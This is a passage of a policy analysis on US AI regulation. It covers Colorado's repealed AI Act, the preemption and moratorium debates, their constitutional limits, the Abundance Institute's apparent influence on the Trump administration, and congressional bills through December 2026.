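In *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, Frazier and Thierer (2025) worried that reporting and audit duties in New York and Illinois would burden small labs and startups. But the Illinois law as enacted does not require an audit of developers with less than $500 million in revenue, though they must still publish a basic report on each frontier model and report serious incidents.

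### Colorado

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 is the Institute's best example of a badly made state law. It applied to AI systems that played a substantial part in "consequential" decisions, such as who gets a job, a loan or an apartment. Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and deployers had to assess their systems' effects in advance. The law regulated uses of AI, as the Institute generally prefers, but it imposed duties before anyone had shown harm.

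In a passage that AEI quotes, Chilson mocked the act for exempting calculators and spellcheckers unless they become "a substantial factor in making a consequential decision". He has a point, because the act's main duties applied only to systems that were a substantial factor in such decisions, so the exemption had almost no effect.

The act's supporters had doubts too. Governor Jared Polis, who signed it, later backed a federal pause on state AI laws. The act's sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, admitted the act was "pretty aggressive", according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

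The act never took effect. Legislators delayed it to June 30, 2026, and on May 14 Polis signed SB 26-189, which repealed and replaced it. The new law drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments but retains duties to tell consumers about automated decisions and to keep records, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation (ArentFox Schiff, *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*). It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave that date on November 20. California's automated-decision rules, which Chilson uses as an example in *Reason*, start the same day and have very different thresholds for whom they cover.

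Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, complains that the final rules will arrive shortly before companies must follow them. The attorney general has said he will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but that promise doesn't bind him. The Chamber wants companies to have at least twelve months after the final rules appear.

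Colorado made a poor law and then replaced it before anyone had to comply. Fu and Phillips-Robins point out that Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill and that Texas heavily narrowed its version. People who trust the states can fairly say that state experiments should work this way. The Institute's side can reply that outside pressure helped. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists the Trump administration's push for preemption among the signs of concern about overregulation that led to the rewrite. Companies also spent two years not knowing which law to prepare for.

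### Preemption, a moratorium and immunity

Preemption, a moratorium and immunity from lawsuits are different policies, though people often treat them as the same. They could lead to different outcomes if, for example, an attacker used a frontier model to shut down hospital computers across several states and the hospitals sued the developer for negligence.

If Congress had replaced state frontier laws with federal rules, the developer would have had to follow those rules, and the hospitals could still have sued for negligence. The Great American AI Act would work in roughly the same way. For three years it would block state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop models, while imposing its own reporting and audit duties.

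Under a bare moratorium, the developer would have had no special safety duties from a state and no new ones from Congress. The hospitals could still have sued for negligence, because negligence law applies to everyone.

Immunity would stop the lawsuit itself. An Illinois bill from February 2026, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), shows what that looks like. A frontier developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report would not be liable for "critical harms" its model caused, unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. Mere carelessness would not be enough. (The bill has almost the same name as the law Illinois did enact, which creates no such shield.)

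Chilson uses this distinction to answer critics who compare preemption to Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. He says Section 230 limited lawsuits that people could already bring, while the White House's 2026 framework for AI legislation would stop states from creating new kinds of lawsuits against developers for harms that other people cause. The framework would keep general tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence.

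He is right that this kind of preemption isn't immunity, but it can have the same result for a victim whom existing law doesn't help. Hayden reports that some states bar companies from arguing in their defense that the AI acted on its own. If a court would otherwise accept that defense, the victim loses whether Congress grants immunity or only overrides the state law that bars the defense. This kind of preemption leaves liability roughly as the courts have set it, which is good for victims only if the courts have adapted the law to AI.

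### The wording of the 2025 moratorium

The House version of the 2025 moratorium would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems sold or used across state lines. An automated decision system could be any process that used AI, statistics or data analysis to produce something like a score or recommendation to influence a human decision. The Senate version would have withheld federal broadband money from states that enforced such laws.

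States could still enforce laws that made AI easier to deploy, and laws that treated AI the same as other systems doing comparable work. The House version also exempted criminal penalties. Frazier and Thierer concluded that fraud, civil rights and product defect law would still apply, and Chilson says the same of the White House framework.

Haykel (2025) tested the moratorium's wording against 16 state laws in *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, written for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favors AI safeguards. Haykel concluded that the moratorium would likely have voided six of them, including Colorado's act and an Illinois law on AI in hiring, and possibly eight more, including a New York law on addictive social media feeds and Tennessee's law against copying a singer's voice. The other two, on how state agencies use AI, would probably have survived.

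The two sides are mostly answering different questions. States would have kept their general laws but lost most of the additions they made because they thought general law was too vague. Illinois, for example, could still have sued an employer for racial discrimination under its general civil rights law. But it would likely have lost the amendment that bars employers from using zip codes as a stand-in for race when AI helps them hire, and requires them to tell employees about the AI.

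The cases Haykel calls "possible" are less certain. Haykel grants that Congress probably wasn't aiming at social media laws, and courts often read federal law narrowly when it is unclear whether Congress meant to override state law.

Frazier and Thierer advised states to write neutral laws instead, for example by strengthening discrimination rules for "all automated decision-making systems used in lending". But the moratorium listed automated decision systems among the things states couldn't regulate. To be reasonably safe from the moratorium, a state's lending law would have had to cover human loan officers too.

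Chilson praises Utah's learning laboratory, which led to a state law on mental health apps. Hayden describes a Utah law, apparently the same one, that makes mental health chatbots disclose that they aren't human and bars companies from selling users' identifiable data. The moratorium would probably have allowed the laboratory, because it makes AI easier to deploy, but it would probably have stopped Utah from turning what it learned there into this law, because the law singles out AI.

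### What the Constitution allows

Some opponents of state AI laws hope that courts will strike them down without action by Congress. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and under the dormant Commerce Clause, courts can also block state laws that discriminate against other states or unduly burden trade between them.

The Supreme Court made it harder to challenge state laws over their effects in other states in National Pork Producers Council v. Ross (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very small pens. Nearly all pork sold in California came from other states, so farmers in Iowa had to change their barns to keep selling there. The Court refused to strike down the law merely because it changed how people did business in other states. Courts can still strike down a neutral law whose burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds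 its local benefits, but challengers rarely succeed.

A frontier developer in Texas is in much the same position as a pig farmer in Iowa. SB 53 applies to it on the same terms as to a developer in San Francisco. The nationwide effect of California's rules is therefore a weak argument in court, but it is still a good argument to make to Congress, which can override a state law without proving it unconstitutional.

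Congress can regulate private companies, but it can't simply order states not to legislate. In Murphy v. NCAA (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that barred states from authorizing sports betting, because the law gave orders to the states without regulating anyone else. Fu and Phillips-Robins read the decision as requiring a federal scheme that regulates private conduct, which is a problem for a moratorium that only bars state laws.

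Frazier and Thierer point to cases in which Congress blocked state rules and put nothing in their place. Besides the ban on internet access taxes, they cite the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which stopped states from regulating airlines' fares and routes. In Murphy, the Court explained that the airline law was valid because it gave airlines a federal right to do business free of such state rules. A carefully drafted law could give AI developers a similar right. This is a decent answer, but the right would be much broader than the airlines', and a law that also imposed federal duties on developers would be more likely to survive a court challenge.

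### The states' reply

Fu and Phillips-Robins think the best division between state and federal rules depends on the market. Local rules make sense where local conditions matter, as in housing, insurance and policing, and states already know those fields. Developing a model is a national business with large fixed costs, and judging whether a model could help build a biological weapon takes expertise that the federal government is better placed to gather. They think the case for federal rules is strongest in these last two areas. Their argument supports Chilson on frontier models but not on much of what the moratorium would have covered.

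State officials reply that they are acting because Congress isn't. According to the Daily Herald, Governor JB Pritzker made this argument to reporters before he signed SB 315, and accused many in Washington of being "captive to special interests" that profit from having no regulation. The Institute calls state action premature, but Congress may take years to act.

Sponsors of the three frontier laws went further in September. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) asked the frontier labs to agree among themselves on a pace of development that outsiders could verify, until safety research catches up. They said this would not replace state, federal or international action, and they didn't discuss preemption. The statement isn't binding, but five legislators from three states were asking for slower AI development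 everywhere, which would understandably alarm someone who already thinks a few states have too much say.

The laws in California, New York and Illinois nevertheless let a developer comply by meeting a federal standard that the state accepts as equivalent. Illinois would accept only a standard that also required independent audits. A federal rule without audits might therefore satisfy California and New York, but the developer would still have to hire an auditor for Illinois unless Congress overrode that state's law.

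## What the Institute asked of Washington and what Washington did

The Trump administration has done much of what the Abundance Institute asked for, but it might have done the same without being asked. The overlap alone doesn't show that the Institute influenced the administration's decisions.

"Influence" is best kept for outcomes that would have been less likely without the Institute. Access means only that officials listened. Agreement means that the Institute and the government wanted the same thing, which can happen even if they never speak.

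### Who listened

The Institute clearly has access to Congress. Chilson testified to two House subcommittees on consecutive days in April 2025. On April 2, in *The Vibrant AI Competitive Landscape* (2025), he told a Judiciary subcommittee that AI was highly competitive and that the main threat to competition was overregulation. He pointed out that 11 developers had built GPT-4-level models in 2024. He also relied on the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that established firms often shape regulation to keep rivals out.

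Neither subcommittee was part of Energy and Commerce, the committee that wrote the 2025 moratorium. Chilson testified before that committee in June 2026, at a hearing on bills about robotics, quantum computing, open-source AI and other subjects. The majority party picks most of the witnesses at such hearings, so an invitation often means its members expect to like the testimony.

In January 2026 the Institute's Chilson also signed the *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026) from Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group. The letter urged Congress to override state AI laws temporarily while it worked out a lasting national approach. Alliance for the Future's *Why We Signed the Coalition Letter on Federal AI Preemption* credits Americans for Prosperity with leading the effort. In April Chilson cited a second letter, in which more than thirty organizations endorsed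 the White House's plan for AI legislation.

Senator Ted Cruz gave the Institute more public credit than most. In September 2025 he introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies test products under relaxed federal rules, and his office listed the Institute among the bill's notable supporters, Common Dreams reported. The listing shows that Cruz's office valued the Institute's endorsement, but not that the Institute changed the bill.

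### The requests of March 2025

The best place to look for the Institute's influence is the advice it gave before the administration settled its policy. In early 2025 the White House asked the public what should go into its AI Action Plan, and got more than 10,000 responses. The Institute submitted Chilson and Smith's *Comment on Request for Information* (2025), dated March 14. It includes a standard line that lets the government reuse the contents without attribution, so any borrowing would be hard to trace.

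The administration published the Action Plan in July 2025, and President Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws that December. The table compares the main requests with what followed.

| The Institute's request | What the government did |
|---|---|
| Make some federal funds depend on a state's AI laws | The Action Plan told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding discretionary money. The December order targeted leftover broadband funds and other grants. |
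| Support a private lawsuit against state laws under the dormant Commerce Clause | The December order created a Justice Department task force to sue states directly. |
| Seek a federal law overriding restrictive state laws | The White House proposed one in March 2026. Congress has not passed it. |
| Rename the AI Safety Institute the "AI Standards Institute" and fold it back into its parent agency | In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but kept it as a distinct center inside the agency. |
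| Set up a regulatory sandbox across federal agencies | The Action Plan endorsed sandboxes and Cruz wrote a bill. Congress has not passed it. |
| Exempt federal contractors' AI products from state rules that hinder their work | Neither the plan nor the order did this. |
| Have the vice president's office review every federal AI rule | Neither the plan nor the order did this. |

That is a good record for a new think tank, but the administration was already heading this way. In January 2025 Trump had signed an order that made American "dominance" in AI the goal, and the Institute's comment opens by praising it. In February Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he hadn't come to talk about AI safety. The AI Safety Institute would probably have been renamed soon under Trump and Vance, regardless of the comments written in March.

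Other groups with more money or a longer record wanted the same things. Thierer had proposed a "learning period" moratorium on AI rules for R Street in May 2024, almost a year before the House took up the idea. In September 2025, he testified at the hearing "AI at a Crossroads" and urged a House subcommittee to write a national framework promptly. In February 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published its own argument about the roles of Congress and the states, which Chilson and Smith cite in their comment. The firm also argued that laws like New York's RAISE Act violate the Commerce Clause. LawAI, a legal research group, rejects that claim as a policy judgment presented as constitutional law.

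The funding request is probably the one most likely to have influenced Washington, because it was so specific. Chilson and Smith suggested using BEAD, the federal program that pays states to extend broadband. In June 2025 the Senate tied its version of the moratorium to BEAD money, and the December order used BEAD again.

Senate budget rules are a simpler explanation for tying the ban on enforcing state AI laws to BEAD money, and a Senate aide could easily have thought of doing so without reading the Institute's comment. The Senate was working on a budget bill, which can pass with a bare majority only if its provisions mainly affect spending or revenue. A plain ban would probably have failed that test, so its supporters needed to attach it to federal money, and BEAD had over $40 billion for states.

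Washington didn't grant some of the Institute's requests. One was for a law limiting the liability of companies that develop general-purpose models when someone else uses the model to cause damage. Chilson now stresses that preemption isn't immunity, which is true of the bills he has defended. But the 2025 proposal could have blocked lawsuits that people can already bring, so it would have worked as partial immunity. Chilson and Smith also proposed a safe harbor, under which developers who followed some light practices would be exempt from other state and federal requirements.

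### From the moratorium to the December order

The House passed the ten-year moratorium, which the Institute supported, on May 22, 2025, as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The bill was a huge tax and spending package that passed by one vote, and most members were voting on its tax and Medicaid provisions rather than the moratorium.

The proposal met more resistance in the Senate. Forty state attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors opposed it. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, worried about its effect on her state's law against copying singers' voices and on laws protecting children online. She and Cruz agreed on a five-year version with exceptions for such laws, but she dropped the deal a day later, saying Congress shouldn't block the states until it had passed protections of its own.

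On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) calls this a clear rejection of the moratorium. It was, but the margin overstates the opposition, because Cruz and other supporters also voted to remove it once they knew they had lost.

Republican leaders tried again that November. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025), written for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, says they considered adding preemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) also describes lawmakers circulating the language. Trump publicly backed them, demanding "one Federal Standard" instead of 50 state regimes.

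LawAI's Charlie Bullock thought the attempt was unlikely to succeed, and negotiators did leave preemption out of the defense bill. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports that Senate Majority Leader John Thune called it "controversial" and said both sides were dug in. It also describes a $150 million lobbying war over the issue. By comparison, the Institute's total revenue in 2024 was about $7 million.

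On December 11, days after Congress had refused to act, Trump signed an executive order that closely resembles the "Anti-Patchwork Executive Order" the Institute had requested in March, both in purpose and in two of its main tools. Still, an executive order was the obvious option left, so he might have signed one even without the Institute's request.

An order can't repeal a state law, though. A state that doesn't need the grant money can keep its law unless a court strikes it down. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that six months later, states were increasingly passing AI laws.

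### The White House framework

The December order also called for a legislative proposal, and the White House released a four-page one in March 2026. It asks Congress to override state laws that impose "undue burdens" and says states shouldn't regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. States would keep their general fraud and consumer protection laws, their zoning power over data centers, and control over their own agencies' use of AI.

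The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Strikes the Right Balance* notes that the framework also backs regulatory sandboxes, which the Institute had asked for a year earlier.

Chilson endorsed the framework in April and compared it to the term sheet that parties to a business deal write before the contract. He told critics who called it empty that each of its seven sections takes a position on an issue Congress is debating. He told those who saw only preemption in it that six of the sections cover other subjects, such as protecting children and keeping data centers from raising household electricity bills. But a term sheet for frontier safety would have to specify what developers owe the public in return for freedom from state rules, and his defense of the framework doesn't mention any testing or reporting duties for frontier models.

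### The Great American AI Act

The draft Great American AI Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, does put duties on developers. *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, June 4, 2026) presents the draft as a request for feedback before a formal bill. Obernolte had backed the 2025 moratorium and had spent months looking for a Democratic partner. Trahan wrote that the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to join him. The main cause of this compromise was therefore probably a new model rather than a policy paper.

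*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes the draft's main safety provisions. Frontier developers would publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and let independent auditors check their work. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would get $100 million a year and the power to write rules for the auditors. It would also leave its parent agency, the opposite of what the Institute had requested in 2025.

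In exchange, states couldn't enforce any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model" for three years. Bullock calls the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI, but would vote against it as written. He thinks courts would ask what a state law does in practice, not just what it says it regulates. In 2012, for example, the Supreme Court considered a California ban on selling meat from pigs that couldn't walk. Federal law barred states from regulating slaughterhouses, and the Court treated the sales ban as an order to slaughterhouses.

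By the same reasoning, Bullock argues, the draft could override a chatbot law if companies can realistically obey that law only by changing how they train their models. He thinks the draft would almost certainly override Texas's AI law and Colorado's new one, and perhaps some laws protecting children from chatbots. He worries even more about laws that states haven't written yet. As models grow more dangerous, states might pass stricter laws in 2027 or 2028, and the draft would block many of them while Congress did nothing further.

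Chilson's reply, *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, argues that Bullock keeps writing "AI development" where the draft has "AI model development". A model is the set of numbers that training produces, and a company can change a chatbot in many ways without retraining its model. Idaho, for instance, requires chatbot operators to have a protocol for users who talk about suicide. An operator can comply by adding a filter that detects such messages and shows a crisis line. The draft also expressly protects state laws about what happens after a model is deployed.

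Chilson is right about the word, and it leaves most of the laws on Bullock's list outside the draft's scope. Colorado's law, for example, mostly binds companies that build or use decision software, and few of them train models. Chilson concedes that the draft would cover a few laws besides the three on frontier safety, such as California's rule that developers document their training data.

But the draft is somewhat broader than he makes it sound. He points out that only a few companies build frontier models, but the preemption clause covers "any" model, and the draft counts fine-tuning (training an existing model a little further for a particular job) as development. A startup that fine-tunes a free model to coach teenagers would therefore count as developing a model. A state could still regulate the coaching app, but it couldn't tell the startup what to aim for in the fine-tuning.

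A harder case would be a state law requiring that a chatbot never give a child instructions for self-harm, even when the child tries to trick it. If filters can't ensure that but retraining can, a law written about a product would in practice require changes to training. Chilson doubts a court would say that such a law "specifically" regulates model development. Bullock expects that it might. No earlier statute uses that phrase, so neither can point to a ruling that settles the question.

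In his post, Chilson defends the preemption clause and asks for a fair hearing, but he does not endorse the whole draft. Still, his position had changed since March 2025, when he and Smith wrote that models posed no inherent risk to consumers until someone applied them to a purpose. By the summer of 2026, after the export-control episode, he saw more room than ever for a deal in Congress on governing model development.

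### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a bill on July 23, developed from the draft's frontier provisions, according to Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill largely answers Bullock's objection. As described in Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, it would preempt only new state transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers concerning catastrophic risk. State laws protecting minors and state rules on how people deploy and use AI would survive. The bill comes close to the swap of state frontier laws for a federal equivalent that Bullock had said would be "a very reasonable compromise".

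It seems to leave room for some of the future laws he wanted to protect. A state law requiring a model to pass a bioweapons test before release would impose a different kind of duty, although a developer would surely argue otherwise in court. But the summary gives no end date for the preemption, which the draft limited to three years.

The bill places more duties on larger developers. The company from the earlier comparison of state laws, with $2 billion in annual revenue, would count as a "large" developer if it had spent $3 billion on AI over the past three years. It would have to publish a safety framework, register with the Commerce Department and pay for a yearly audit of its compliance. A "very large" developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also have to give a licensed outside body continuing access to judge whether its safeguards were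 good enough.

A single national rule wouldn't necessarily be lighter than state rules. The maximum penalty for neglecting these duties is $1 million per violation per day, so our large developer could owe $30 million for going 30 days without a framework, whereas the maximum under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation. State attorneys general could also choose to receive the reports and enforce the federal rules themselves.

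The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model or its release after finding an imminent risk of catastrophe. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing and then go to court. Disobeying an order could cost it up to $10 million per violation per day. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds.

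These limits resemble the clear standards and open procedures that Chilson and Thierer asked for in June in place of improvised export controls. They like the power itself less. The Institute seems to have taken no public position on the bill, so it's unclear whether it would accept an emergency brake in return for national rules.

In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the bill still overrides state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. The House referred the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no further action.

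### The Senate draft and the new Congress

By September there were dozens of AI bills in Congress (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). The one closest to a deal was a bipartisan Senate draft. It would override state AI laws, but also put a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, citing Reuters). The final version of SB 1047, which the Institute fought, contained a similar duty of care.

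The negotiators hadn't published the text, although AI labs and advocacy groups were already giving Senate staff comments on it, according to Semafor. Some progressives wanted much stricter regulation. Senator Bernie Sanders was planning a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, and Representative Ro Khanna called for government certification of new models. The Institute seems to have said nothing publicly about the Senate draft. It would presumably like the preemption and dislike the power to block models, which goes further than anything in the state laws it complains about.

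Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington State, had her own frontier AI framework by October. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) responded that a federal framework could help only if it replaced state rules. The Abundance Institute appears to have published no view of Cantwell's proposal either.

The November elections didn't resolve any of this. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), Londono notes that members of the incoming Congress want stricter AI rules, while the administration still prefers a light touch and can veto what they pass. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Preemption is also hard to pass, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. In June, Jung had concluded in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026)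 that preemption would require a bipartisan compromise.

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no general preemption of state AI laws. Any bill it doesn't pass by early January will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.
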